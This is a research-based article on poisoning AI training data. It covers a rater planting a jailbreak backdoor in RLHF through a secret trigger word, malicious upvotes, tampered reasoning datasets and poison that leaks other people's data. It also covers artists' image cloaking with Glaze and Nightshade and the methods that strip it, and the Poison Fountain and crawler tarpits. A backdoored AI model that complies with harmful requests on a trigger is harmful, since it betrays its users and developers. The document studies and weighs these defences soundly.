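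The designers had dismissed this kind of poisoning a year earlier, partly because they calculated that an attacker guessing at random would get three control words right only once in 10^15 attempts. That calculation didn't apply to the members of Anonymous, who could read the control words. The random assignment of words and the need for matching answers protected the books instead.

### One malicious rater

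Ratings have a more direct effect on a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The chat model then writes new answers and is trained to produce more like those the reward model scores highly.

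In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered how a single dishonest rater might try to plant a backdoor in a chatbot. The rater would add a secret word to harmful requests and mark the more harmful answer as the safer one, aiming to make the finished chatbot comply with any harmful request containing the word. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering a public Anthropic dataset of roughly 42,500 comparisons, in which the person who wrote each prompt also chose between the two answers. They then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the altered data.

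Corrupting the reward model took very little poisoned data. Before poisoning, the smaller reward model scored the safe answer higher in 73 percent of test pairs, with or without the secret word. After the researchers poisoned 212 comparisons, or 0.5 percent, its accuracy fell to 42.5 percent when the word was present but stayed around 74 percent when it was absent.

The chat model was much harder to change. The backdoor appeared only when about 5 percent of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. At two minutes each, one person would need 70 hours to supply them. A rater can mislabel the answers shown during data collection, but not the new ones that the chat model writes later. Training then reinforces a harmful answer only if the chat model writes it and the reward model scores it well. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the method tolerates bad labels because honest raters often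 disagree.

They say the 5 percent requirement is probably impractical, even though their set-up favoured the attacker by having no checks on raters and using the same prompts to train the reward model and the chat model. A backdoor limited to requests about murder worked at 3 percent.

Other experiments have produced very different thresholds. *SAFER* (2025) cites 2024 research in which poisoning 0.5 percent of the data was enough to plant a backdoor through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the chat model on people's choices without a separate reward model, so it lacks the stage at which most of Rando and Tramèr's poison lost its effect. Another attack that *SAFER* cites reversed only 0.3 percent of the labels, but choosing which ones required analysing the data, which an ordinary rater could not see.

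There is also evidence that an attacker can need much more poison. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who can only add new comparisons may need many of them. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10 percent of the comparisons to make models criticise AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned to give the hostile answer a higher probability than the alternative, but this carried over only partly to the answers they wrote. DPO trains a model to favour one answer over another, but the model can still be unlikely to write either.

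### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons

A chatbot's users can rate answers without being hired. Like the rater in Rando and Tramèr's study, they can only judge answers that a model has written, so they can't supply the one they want to promote. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, got around this with a simulated user who words a request so that the chatbot sometimes gives a false answer, then upvotes the false answers and downvotes the true ones. This works only if the model's answers vary, because the user can't upvote a false answer that never appears, and upvoting one that always appears teaches the model little.

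The team trained models with 7 billion parameters on sets of 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious. The table shows how often the main test model then chose or wrote the planted material.

| Planted material | Two-option questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal called a wag | 65%, up from 5% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

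The false claims had little effect when the model had to write its own answer, which is how most people use a chatbot. Even 2,000 malicious ratings in a set of 5,000 were not enough. With 5,000 in a set of 10,000, the model gave a poisoned answer 16 percent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that insecure code was easier because the model could already write it and only had to be trained to favor it, whereas a claim about an invented animal contradicted what it had learned. Malicious upvotes would therefore probably fail to spread a false story, but they might get a coding assistant to produce insecure code.

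In the two-option test, success depended more on the number of malicious ratings than on their share. A hundred of them among 10,000 ordinary ratings still produced the false financial claim 73 percent of the time. The main experiments used a training method designed for single upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, the effect was only about 11 percent on two-option questions and 5 percent on open ones. These figures suggest the choice of method matters a great deal, although the researchers describe the two methods as comparable.

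Clicks from ordinary users have influenced a commercial model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have contributed to the problem along with other changes. Nobody had tried to sabotage the model. Many sincere users can push a model in a harmful direction if they tend to upvote the same thing, but the incident does not show that one user among millions could.

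### Why paid work produces careless data

Workers paid a fixed amount per task earn more by working faster, so they may click without reading or have a chatbot write answers they were supposed to write themselves. They gain nothing from damaging the model, and those who want more tasks have a reason to avoid obvious mistakes.

The Time poll shows that pressure for speed can spoil data even when people are unpaid. After giving up on the rude word, members of Anonymous noticed that reCAPTCHA needed only the control word, so they learned to recognise it and skip the other. This doubled their voting speed and gave the book project nothing useful. Maurer, reCAPTCHA's chief engineer, said that people did a "so-so job" of typing only one word, especially those paid to solve the tests.

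Carelessness and sabotage affect a reward model differently. A rater who clicks at random on 1,000 pairs will pick the better answer about 500 times. The right and wrong choices roughly cancel out, so the developer has wasted money and learned nothing. A saboteur who makes the same wrong choice on 1,000 related pairs pushes the model in one direction. Workers who submit machine-written answers only want to finish quickly, but the effect may be closer to sabotage, because a chatbot tends to repeat its mistakes and many workers may use the same one.

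Enough random errors can still do damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* notes that training on human feedback is sensitive to ordinary mistakes and raters' lack of expertise, as well as to deliberate attacks.

### Datasets with altered reasoning

People who upload a whole dataset control every part of it. Public hubs such as Hugging Face and GitHub host many collections of reasoning traces, step-by-step solutions that developers use to train models to work through hard problems. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) lists popular collections with 1,000 to 5.7 million examples each. The most popular, OpenThoughts-114k, had about 76,000 downloads a month.

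Chaudhari and colleagues altered some of the reasoning in such a dataset but left the questions and final answers unchanged, so comparing the answers with known solutions would not reveal the tampering. The altered reasoning still led correctly to the answer, but it contained extra material intended to influence the model on a different subject. In one example, altered solutions to organic chemistry problems led a model to recommend a particular product when someone asked about online privacy. The dataset contained no questions about privacy, so searching for them would not have revealed the tampering either.

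The attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on its target subjects, in tests on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The team used it to insert advertisements, mistaken concepts and security flaws in code. The models' scores on three standard tests of mathematics and science also rose by 10 to 15 percent, presumably because most of the reasoning was still good. Developers often choose datasets by the scores they produce, so a poisoned dataset could spread because it raises scores. A seller could use the attack to put a recommendation into the trained model itself without getting hundreds of forum posts past a web filter.

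Filters that look for unusual text did not catch the altered reasoning. Another model that checked each trace for consistency did better, but it also rejected many clean examples. Human checking would be slow because one trace can run to thousands of tokens.

### Poison that exposes other people's data

Some datasets, such as WildChat, combine many people's conversations. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies a contributor who wants to steal what other contributors have written. A company's specialised training questions can be valuable, and a rival could use them to train a competing model.

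The poisoned examples looked like ordinary requests for a practice question on some topic, followed by a suitable question. They taught the model to respond to such requests with questions it had seen in training, including those from other contributors. Adding 50 poisoned examples to 5,040 honest ones let the researchers recover more of other people's questions almost word for word. The share they could recover rose from 2.4 to 8.8 percent in one model and from 1.9 to 5.9 percent in another.

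Furukawa and Oprea then tried to find the poison with existing methods for detecting anomalies. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned examples that the method flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best detector scored 0.378 out of a possible 1. If its precision and recall were equal, it would find about 38 of 100 poisoned examples and wrongly flag about 62 harmless ones. Anomaly detectors look for examples that differ from the rest, but a request for a mathematics question hardly stands out in a mathematics dataset.

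### Controls on contributors

Since the content often looks normal, developers have reason to check the contributors as well. A common method is to mix in test questions with known answers and drop the people who get them wrong. This works well against careless contributors, because someone who clicks at random will soon fail, but less well against saboteurs. The members of Anonymous planned to answer every control word correctly, and Rando and Tramèr's dishonest rater could be honest about every prompt without the secret word.

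Asking several people the same question is a stronger defence if the developer assigns the questions at random. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, raters judged answers to their own prompts, so a saboteur could choose the subject and also judge the answers. The researchers suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. An honest second rater would mark the safe answer as better despite the secret word, and the example would then train the reward model to ignore that word. However, the developer has to pay more people, and majority voting can discard sincere minority opinions. The method also doesn't suit thumbs-up buttons, because normally only one user sees each conversation and showing it to someone else would raise privacy problems.

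Developers can also limit how much each person contributes. With a limit of 200 comparisons, a saboteur would need 11 accounts to supply 5 percent of the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used. But 200 is close to the number that corrupted their reward model, and equal to the number of malicious ratings in Hillel and colleagues' main tests, so a safe limit might have to be much lower. A limit works only if the developer knows which accounts belong to the same person. That is easier with paid workers, who give payment details, than with users of a free chatbot, who can sign up again under another name.

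None of these methods helps much with an uploaded dataset, because one person or team may have written all of it. Developers can favour datasets from known organisations or pay people to check a sample of the reasoning, but small independent contributors would then find it harder to get their work used.

A developer who scrapes the open web can't apply these controls directly. A crawler copies a comment without identifying who wrote it or how many others the same person has posted elsewhere. The developer can't give the writer a test question, choose the subject, or ask a second person to answer independently, and so has to rely on filters and whatever moderation each website provides.

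## Artists who poison their own images

Developers who scrape pictures from the web usually have no contact with the people who made them, and those people have no say over who copies their work. Some artists have responded by altering the pictures they post so that models trained on them learn something false.

Greg Rutkowski, who has painted for Magic: The Gathering and Dungeons & Dragons, heard from fans in 2022 that people were typing his name into image generators. He searched for himself on Google and found pictures he hadn't made. "Fake works, signed by my name," he told an online meeting of artists that year, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025). *Poisoning the machine*, in University of Chicago Magazine, reports that people use his name up to 150,000 times a month on the image generator Midjourney.

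Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who hosted the meeting, objected to how companies had obtained their training data. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, had used LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion scraped images, for a commercial product. Many artists have since found their work on that list. *Meet Nightshade a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (Keegan, 2023) describes a former illustrator's surprise at finding his own images in a training set.

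Artists can ask to be left out of training data, but they have no way to enforce the request. Spawning, an organisation that collects these requests, recorded 80 million opted-out images within a few months. Lawsuits are slow. Ortiz and two other artists sued four companies in January 2023, and the case was still pending in March 2025. Winning might not stop the imitations either, because, as the University of Cambridge points out, copyright protects particular works and not a style. At the 2022 meeting, Ortiz asked for something more direct, a tool that would make a model produce bananas whenever someone typed her name.

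### Glaze hides an artist's style

Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, attended that meeting because Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator, had written to his lab. She knew of its software for protecting photos from facial recognition and wondered whether it would work on art. It didn't, but within months the lab had built Glaze, which it released for free in March 2023.

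Glaze is a form of image cloaking, which makes small changes to an image that are hard for people to see but mislead models trained on it. An image model converts each picture into features, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. Thousands of tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the features if they all push the features in the same direction. Glaze calculates changes that move the features towards a different style, so a realistic charcoal portrait might have the features of an abstract painting.

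Glaze is meant to stop mimics, who download an artist's pictures and fine-tune an open model on them at home. *Glaze* (2023), the lab's paper on the tool, explains that a model trained on cloaked pictures learns a wrong version of the style and produces recognisably different art when someone asks for that artist's work. The original model that the mimic copied is unharmed. Glaze also does little to protect styles that an open model can already reproduce well, such as Van Gogh's or popular kinds of anime.

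Glaze's makers write on its website that imitation costs artists commissions, damages their reputations with poor copies and feels "akin to identity theft". Glaze works mainly against people who adapt the models of companies like Stability AI, though Kelly McKernan, an artist quoted in Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison*, sees it as a weapon against the companies themselves.

### Nightshade corrupts a concept

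The lab released Nightshade in early 2024 to affect the companies' models. A model trained on a picture of a dog treated with Glaze can still learn what a dog looks like, but Nightshade is meant to make a model connect the word "dog" with something else.

The artist starts with an accurately captioned picture, such as a dog labelled "dog". Nightshade changes the pixels so that the picture's features resemble those of another concept, such as a cat, while limiting how visible the changes are. Someone checking the dataset still sees a dog with the right caption, so the poison is much harder to spot by eye than label flipping, in which the caption is plainly wrong. During training, however, the model receives the word "dog" with the features of a cat and learns to connect them.

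Artists need few poisoned pictures because even a dataset of billions of images contains relatively few of most individual concepts. Poisoned pictures are also unusually consistent. They all push the model towards the same wrong concept, while ordinary photos of dogs push it in slightly different directions because they differ in breed, pose and lighting.

In the Nightshade team's tests, fewer than 100 poisoned images could corrupt Stable Diffusion XL's output for a prompt, a result that *Anti-AI in the Wild* also cites. With 50 poisoned pictures of dogs, the model began to draw dogs with too many limbs, and with 300 it drew cats. The damage spread to related words such as "puppy", "husky" and "wolf", because a model represents words with similar meanings in similar ways. Poisoned images made using one model also worked on others.

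The team found that attacks on many concepts at once could damage the whole model. Zhao calls this "model implosion" and says that after an attack on 500 prompts, the model produces only random pixels. At 100 images per prompt, such an attack would take about 50,000 poisoned images.

These results apply most directly to a company that updates an existing model. For Stable Diffusion XL, the researchers further trained a finished model on a smaller collection that included poisoned images. In a full training run, the same images would be mixed with many more clean ones, as false claims in text are. A hundred poisoned pictures would make up 0.02 percent of the total alongside 500,000 clean pictures of dogs, but 20 percent alongside 400 clean pictures of an obscure fantasy creature. Illustrators like Van Deun, who paints such creatures and prefers Nightshade to Glaze, may therefore have a better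 chance of affecting a model than people who post photos of their pets.

### Raising the price of unlicensed pictures

According to DailyAI, Nightshade's makers aim "not to break models, but to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", so that buying licences becomes a realistic alternative. In The Week's *Nightshade*, Zhao compares using the tool to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge.

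A company that takes pictures without paying still has to find and remove any poisoned ones, and it risks spoiling an expensive training run if it misses some. This will cost more than a licence only if poisoned pictures are common enough to worry companies and expensive enough to clean.

People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. By March 2025 it had more than 2 million downloads and Glaze had more than 5 million, according to Chicago magazine, and by June the two had almost 9 million combined. LightBox Expo's *Ben Y. Zhao*, a speaker profile online in September 2026, gives a total of more than 13 million downloads across 170 countries.

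These figures are a poor guide to the number of altered pictures online. One artist may download several versions, and another may try the program once and never post the result. Glaze runs on the artist's own computer and sends no pictures back, so even its makers can't count most of the images it has processed. Many artists lack a computer powerful enough to run it, so the lab offers a free web version by invitation. On Reddit, cloaking is the most common way opponents of AI report interfering with training data, but only 4.6 percent of all actions in *Anti-AI in the Wild* involved poisoning.

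When artists use Nightshade only on their own work, a company can avoid the damage by leaving that work alone, so the comparison some critics make to a cyberattack is weak. The comparison is stronger when other people repost the images, because a developer who respects the opt-out on an artist's website might still collect a copy from a fan page that has no such notice.

### Simple ways to remove Glaze

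Soon after Glaze was released, Spawning bypassed it in less than an hour, as it reported in *We tested Glaze art cloaking*. In late 2023 other researchers published IMPRESS, a method for removing the cloak. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) replied for the Glaze team in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that IMPRESS had little effect for artists whose work the model had not already learned well.

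Hönig, Rando and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind later ran a more thorough test, described in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but not Nightshade. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists and assumed that every picture available to the mimic was cloaked. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 cloaked pictures and generated images from ten prompts.

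Paid workers on a crowdsourcing site then compared each image with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. Five people judged each pair for quality, and five judged it for style. The success rate is the share of votes for the image made from cloaked art. A rate of 50 percent means the cloak made no difference, and a rate near zero means it worked very well.

Glaze was weaker than its makers had reported, even when the researchers did nothing to remove it. When they used a common fine-tuning program instead of the one the Glaze team had tested, mimicry succeeded 30 percent of the time. The Glaze team's results had implied at most 10 percent. Artists can't control which program a mimic chooses, so a protection that depends on that choice is unreliable.

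The most effective removal method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a picture to disrupt the cloak, then uses an AI tool for enlarging images to replace the noise with plausible detail. It raised the median success rate to at least 40 percent for all three protections. The rate was 42.2 percent for historical artists and 43.5 percent for contemporary ones, which suggests that noisy upscaling did not share the weakness IMPRESS had shown with lesser-known artists.

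When the researchers took the best of four methods for each image, the results beat those from unprotected art. This comparison favours the mimic, who gets four attempts against one, but a real mimic could also try several methods and keep the best picture. The results varied widely among the ten artists, and an artist cannot check in advance how well the cloak will work. Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to help study the tools' weaknesses, so the judges were not experts, though they may resemble the customers an artist could lose.

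### A dispute over imperfect protection

The Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling significantly weakened the first version of Glaze and had some effect on version 2.0. It objected that the method also destroys parts of the original, especially in faces and textured or high-contrast art, so a mimic who removes more of the cloak learns less of the style. But the team had tested its own implementation of the method, and it later acknowledged that Hönig and colleagues' code produced better images.

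The team says noisy upscaling works best against art with smooth, flat colours. Glaze's changes are also most visible in such art, so artists who work in this style lose the most image quality and get the least protection.

The team released version 2.1 to resist the new method. Hönig and colleagues argue that updates can't solve the underlying problem, because the artist has to act first. Once a mimic has saved a cloaked picture, the artist can't change that copy, and the mimic can wait for a better removal method. Uploading a newly cloaked version doesn't help if an internet archive still has the old one.

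Zhao's team also says that Glaze is not a permanent solution, but disagrees with Hönig and colleagues about whether to offer it anyway. Hönig and colleagues think it gives artists a false sense of security and may lead them to post work they would otherwise have kept offline. Zhao's team compares it to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them.

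An improved version of Glaze, like an improved spam filter, can protect only what comes after it. Old spam does no further harm, but a picture that someone has already copied can still be used to train a model. Glaze could still help an artist who would have posted the work anyway and whose imitators are careless, because even the 30 percent rate shows that the cloak usually made the copies worse. But Glaze's protection is a poor reason to post work the artist would otherwise have kept private.

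### LightShed finds and cleans poisoned pictures

A company that scrapes billions of images needs to find the poisoned ones before it can clean them. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does both. It works because anyone can download Nightshade and Glaze, run them on clean pictures and compare the results with the originals. The Glaze team keeps its code secret to make attacks harder, but this approach needs only the program's output.

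LightShed trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs something from the compressed version. Here it learns to ignore what the picture shows and reconstruct only the pattern that the cloaking tool added. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the next steps. LightShed measures the entropy of the reconstructed pattern, which is roughly how much varied detail it contains. If the entropy is above a threshold, LightShed marks the picture as poisoned and subtracts the pattern:

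cleaned picture = poisoned picture − reconstructed pattern

In Foerster and colleagues' tests, LightShed detected 99.98 percent of Nightshade images and never flagged a clean one. At that rate, artists would have to post about 500,000 poisoned images of the same concept to get 100 past the filter. LightShed also worked on images altered with Glaze and other tools, and one trained detector could recognise several kinds of cloaking.

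The high detection rate applies to cloaking methods that LightShed was trained on. A new version of Nightshade might evade it until someone generates examples and retrains it, which would take little effort for a company that already handles billions of pictures. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* attributes LightShed's success to the regular structure of existing cloaks and explores more varied patterns. Foerster and colleagues present their work as a step towards better protection for artists, not as a product for AI companies.

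Other methods don't need matching pairs of clean and cloaked images. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) uses ready-made models that turn one picture into an altered version. This makes it easier for both home users and companies to clean images, and weakens the argument that Nightshade makes using unlicensed pictures more expensive than buying licences.

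Whether detection harms the artist depends on what the company does next. If it deletes every poisoned picture, Nightshade works as an opt-out, which is enough for an artist who only wanted to keep their work out of training. If it cleans the pictures and trains on them, the artist has gained nothing. A company with plenty of other pictures might prefer to delete the poisoned ones, because that is simpler and avoids training on damaged images. But someone who wants to mimic a particular artist's style has no substitute for that artist's pictures and will clean them.

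### Captions, old links and licences

Nightshade relies on text that names the concept under attack, such as a caption or the words near a picture. Some developers discard that text and have another model caption each image. If the model mistakes a dog in a poisoned image for a cat, the new caption matches the false features and does little to corrupt the word "dog". If it correctly writes "dog", the poison still works. Zhao says Nightshade has no effect on classifiers, which suggests that captioning models may often describe the picture correctly and leave the poison intact. In 2025 Stanley Wu, a doctoral student in Zhao's lab, was studying how to mislead captioning models too.

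Developers can also use collections compiled before 2023, when neither tool existed, but many of these are lists of links. If an artist replaces the files on their own website with cloaked versions, anyone who downloads the collection later will get those versions. This has the same effect as taking over an expired domain, except that the artist already owns the domain. A developer who checks each file against its original hash would reject the replacements. The artist's pictures would then stay out of the training data, but they would not damage the model.

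Strangers have little opportunity to poison licensed picture libraries or licensed text. Contributors could still upload altered pictures, but those who expect payment have little reason to. If more companies bought licences, Nightshade's makers would have achieved their aim. Artists would still have to worry about home users, who can scrape a portfolio and fine-tune an open model on it.

Nobody has publicly shown that Nightshade damaged an image generator in commercial use. Outsiders might not know if it had, because a company that noticed distorted images during testing could return to an earlier version of the model and remove the poisoned pictures without announcing it. There is also no direct evidence that fear of poisoning has led a company to buy licences. Public criticism has had a more visible effect. In March 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT image model that could imitate the style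 of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. After the ensuing debate, OpenAI announced that it would block some requests for the styles of living artists.

Musicians are trying similar methods. Tools such as Poison Pill already exist, and researchers at Washington University in St. Louis are developing a version of Glaze for audio recordings. Hönig and colleagues expect audio and video protections to have the same weakness as image protections, because a musician can't alter a recording that someone has already saved.

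## Poison Fountain and the crawler tarpits

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates faulty code and text, which website owners can pass to AI crawlers. It became widely known in January 2026 through an article in The Register, a technology news site. The people behind it want to damage AI models regardless of who builds them or how much the builders pay for data, whereas many artists who use Nightshade would be satisfied if AI companies didn't use their pictures.

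The project's website cites Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies modern AI and who now warns about its dangers. According to Futurism, the site calls machine intelligence "a threat to the human species". A person involved told The Register that "what's left is weapons" because nobody can stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

### Who runs Poison Fountain

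Most of what the public knows about the members comes from that unnamed person, who said the members work for major American AI companies. Futurism attributed the claim to The Register's source, but Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) stated as fact that people directly involved in developing AI had conceived the project. No member appears to have come forward by name. An outsider could have built the same service, so its existence doesn't confirm the claim.

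The size of the group is also uncertain. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, the November 2026 study of online opposition to AI, refers to a single developer who runs the service and promotes it on Reddit. It dates the release to December 2025, a month before the press coverage.

In atomic128's *Poison Fountain*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, two commenters suspected a hidden motive but offered no evidence. One hinted that insiders with shares in the leading companies would profit if poison kept new competitors out. The other wondered whether the project was a disguised way to collect training data.

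### How a website passes on the feed

A participating website checks whether a request seems to come from an AI crawler. If it does, the site fetches material from Poison Fountain and sends it to the crawler instead of the normal page. Human readers see the usual site. The feed produces different code or text for every request, and the developer can change the poison for every participating site at once.

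Other sites use hidden links. *Discourse Poison Fountain* describes an add-on for the forum software Discourse that places links where readers can't see them. By default, it also lists the poisoned pages in robots.txt, a file site owners use to ask crawlers to stay out of parts of a site. Crawlers that obey the file never receive the poison, so the add-on, like Nightshade, penalizes companies that ignore a request. Poison Fountain's founders, however, declared war on machine intelligence in general.

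The poison looks like ordinary code or prose. In one sample, posted in atomic128's thread, a program for satellite calculations gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres, about 1,000 too many, and subtracts the satellite's altitude from the radius instead of adding it. Another sample, in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, is a fluent news report about a nonexistent baseball team called the Fort Worth Astros.

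Website owners take a risk by joining. As one Hacker News commenter warned, a site that passes on whatever a stranger's server sends could end up hosting material its owner would never have agreed to publish.

### Tarpits waste a crawler's time

A crawler tarpit is software that traps automated page collectors in an endless maze of generated pages. In January 2025 a programmer using the name Aaron B released Nepenthes, a tarpit named after a carnivorous plant. Crawlers normally follow the links they find, and Nepenthes gives them random links that lead only to more generated pages, according to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*. The pages load slowly on purpose. A website owner can use the maze to hide real pages among thousands of fake ones or to waste an AI company's computing power.

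Aaron B's anger was mainly political. He told 404 Media that the internet was becoming a machine for extracting money, that oligarchs were in charge, and that boycotts and voting no longer worked. He was also reacting to heavy crawler traffic. OpenAI's crawler had visited one deliberately pointless website more than 3 million times in a day, and Anthropic's had visited the repair site iFixit more than a million times in a day. A website owner can use a tarpit just to reduce such traffic, without caring whether any model gets worse.

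Iocaine, another tarpit from January 2025, is "purely about generating garbage" and does not try to slow crawlers, according to its documentation, *iocaine 2.0.0*. The website's server sends this garbage to AI crawlers and normal pages to everyone else. United Nations University describes the purpose as slowly poisoning the data of companies that ignore robots.txt.

| Tool | What a crawler receives | Developer's main aim |
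|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | Fluent code and text, much of it wrong | Damage the trained model |
| Nepenthes | Slow pages of links and meaningless prose | Waste the crawler's time |
| Iocaine | Titles, strings of words and links | Fill the collected data with garbage |

*Anti-AI in the Wild* compares how the researchers' own crawler moved through a private copy of Iocaine and through an ordinary site with pages of the same size and the same number of links. The crawler covered the whole ordinary site in 395 requests, but without a set limit it would have kept crawling Iocaine indefinitely. Each request to Iocaine produced an average of 4.37 new addresses, and 5,053 remained unvisited when the researchers stopped the test at 1,500 requests.

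Many crawlers probably have such a limit. Someone claiming to run an AI company said on Hacker News that tarpits were easy to avoid. Aaron B replied that several million lines in his server logs showed that even Google's crawler had failed to avoid them. But a large crawler can make many requests to one site while it collects pages elsewhere, so the logs don't show how much the tarpit hindered it. United Nations University reports that OpenAI's crawler has escaped Nepenthes. Tarpits can also catch crawlers unrelated to AI. According to the project's description, quoted by OSnews, Nepenthes will trap almost anything that enters it.

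### Few people report poisoning text

The researchers, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, collected 931,640 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2026. The posts came from 21 communities devoted to opposing, defending or arguing about AI, and from four general ones. The team searched for the names of known tools and related terms, then used a language model to identify 3,312 posts that described a concrete action against AI.

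Only 151 of these posts, or 4.6 percent, concerned data poisoning, and 64 concerned tarpits. Image cloaking was much more common, and the researchers put most posts about Nightshade in that category. Of the 151 poisoning posts, 59 came from Poison Fountain's own forum. The real share of poisoning posts may be lower, because the search missed most actions that involved no named tool, such as opting out of training.

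The count also overstates how many people used a tool, since it includes posts that only discussed one or asked how to use it. The team therefore read full discussions of nine tools, including the comments. Of the 45 discussions that mentioned Poison Fountain, 12 included a claim that someone had installed one of the tools.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* found that Poison Fountain's forum depends heavily on one person, the developer who opened it in February 2026. The developer wrote 53.6 percent of the posts whose author was known and 22.9 percent of the 3,182 comments, and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June. Claims that the poison works appeared in 39.5 percent of the forum's discussions, and doubts appeared in 16.3 percent.

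People who share these tools are not especially abusive. Of the people who posted about an action against AI, 27.4 percent had also posted something rude or insulting, compared with 11.4 percent of all authors in the data. Most of that difference is because they post more often. They were less likely to be abusive than equally active members of the same community.

### Two thirds of the samples contain errors

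The team collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026, and 98 percent were unique. Three researchers checked 322 of them for invented commands, misused commands, false facts and broken logic. They found at least one of these defects in 66.5 percent of the code samples and 69.6 percent of the text samples.

Broken logic was the most common problem in the text samples, affecting 62.7 percent of them, while 41.8 percent stated a false fact. Of the code samples, 56.7 percent had broken logic and 57.9 percent misused a real command from another piece of software. One code sample had two branches swapped, so it recorded a value as missing whenever the value was present.

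The audit confirms that the feed contains many errors, but about a third of the samples had none that the checkers could find, so a crawler collects usable material along with the poison. The researchers didn't audit ordinary code in the same way. Programmers publish plenty of unfinished and faulty work, so it is unclear how much worse the feed is than ordinary code.

Several Hacker News commenters thought an AI company could use a language model to check whether a document made sense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested a version of this by giving six models the human checkers' instructions. The best model, Kimi-K2, matched the human verdict on 80 percent of the documents. GPT-5.4-mini found defects in 64.6 percent of the samples, close to the humans' 68 percent overall, but often flagged different ones. The models had the most trouble with errors that required reading the whole document. Stronger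 models might do better, but running them on billions of pages would be expensive.

### What reached Common Crawl

Poison can affect a model only if a crawler stores it. AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect, so the researchers searched Common Crawl. They used Reddit posts to identify eight public addresses whose operators said they served generated material. Common Crawl had stored output from three of them between January and June 2026.

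| Source | Distinct documents in Common Crawl |
|---|---|
| Nepenthes | 495 |
| A tarpit that a blogger built | 55 |
| Poison Fountain | 14 |
| Five other addresses | 0 |
| Total | 564 |

Poison Fountain may have contributed so little because its feed is plain text, whereas a tarpit keeps giving the crawler new links to follow. Iocaine is missing from the table because nobody had disclosed its developer's websites on Reddit. When the researchers checked those sites separately, they found another 4,353 documents in the archive.

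Common Crawl had captured three sources, all run by the tools' developers. The team also checked one independent website that relayed Poison Fountain's feed and found no record of the site in the archive. The campaign is supposed to spread through volunteers' websites, but the study found no case in which one had delivered the poison to Common Crawl.

Fourteen is still a minimum, because other volunteers may run the feed without announcing it and commercial crawlers may have collected more. Searching the web for known errors would not find these copies, because every defect the checkers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 documents, and the phrases that recurred were ordinary ones from genuine software.

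Pages in the archive don't always end up in training datasets. The researchers looked for the tools' output in FineWeb, a large public dataset built from Common Crawl. FineWeb ends in June 2025, before Poison Fountain began, but Common Crawl had captured 53 Nepenthes pages by then. The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb from two monthly crawls that had captured 36 of those pages. They found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents. It contained a nonsensical sentence about the Red Sox and the Dutch.

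That is close to the expected result. When the team ran archived Nepenthes pages through its copy of FineWeb's pipeline, 3 percent survived, which would be about one of the 36. The page is good evidence that a tarpit's output can enter a public training dataset through the normal collection process, but one page of nonsense among hundreds of millions would have no noticeable effect on a model.

### Why the filters keep false code

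*Anti-AI in the Wild* ran the tools' output and several kinds of genuine material through four public curation pipelines, StarCoder2's for code and three others for web text.

| Material | StarCoder2 | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain code | 93.6% | – | – | – |
| Unfiltered code from GitHub | 95.0% | – | – | – |
| Poison Fountain text | – | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
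| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | – | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | – | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes, based on web text | – | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | – | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

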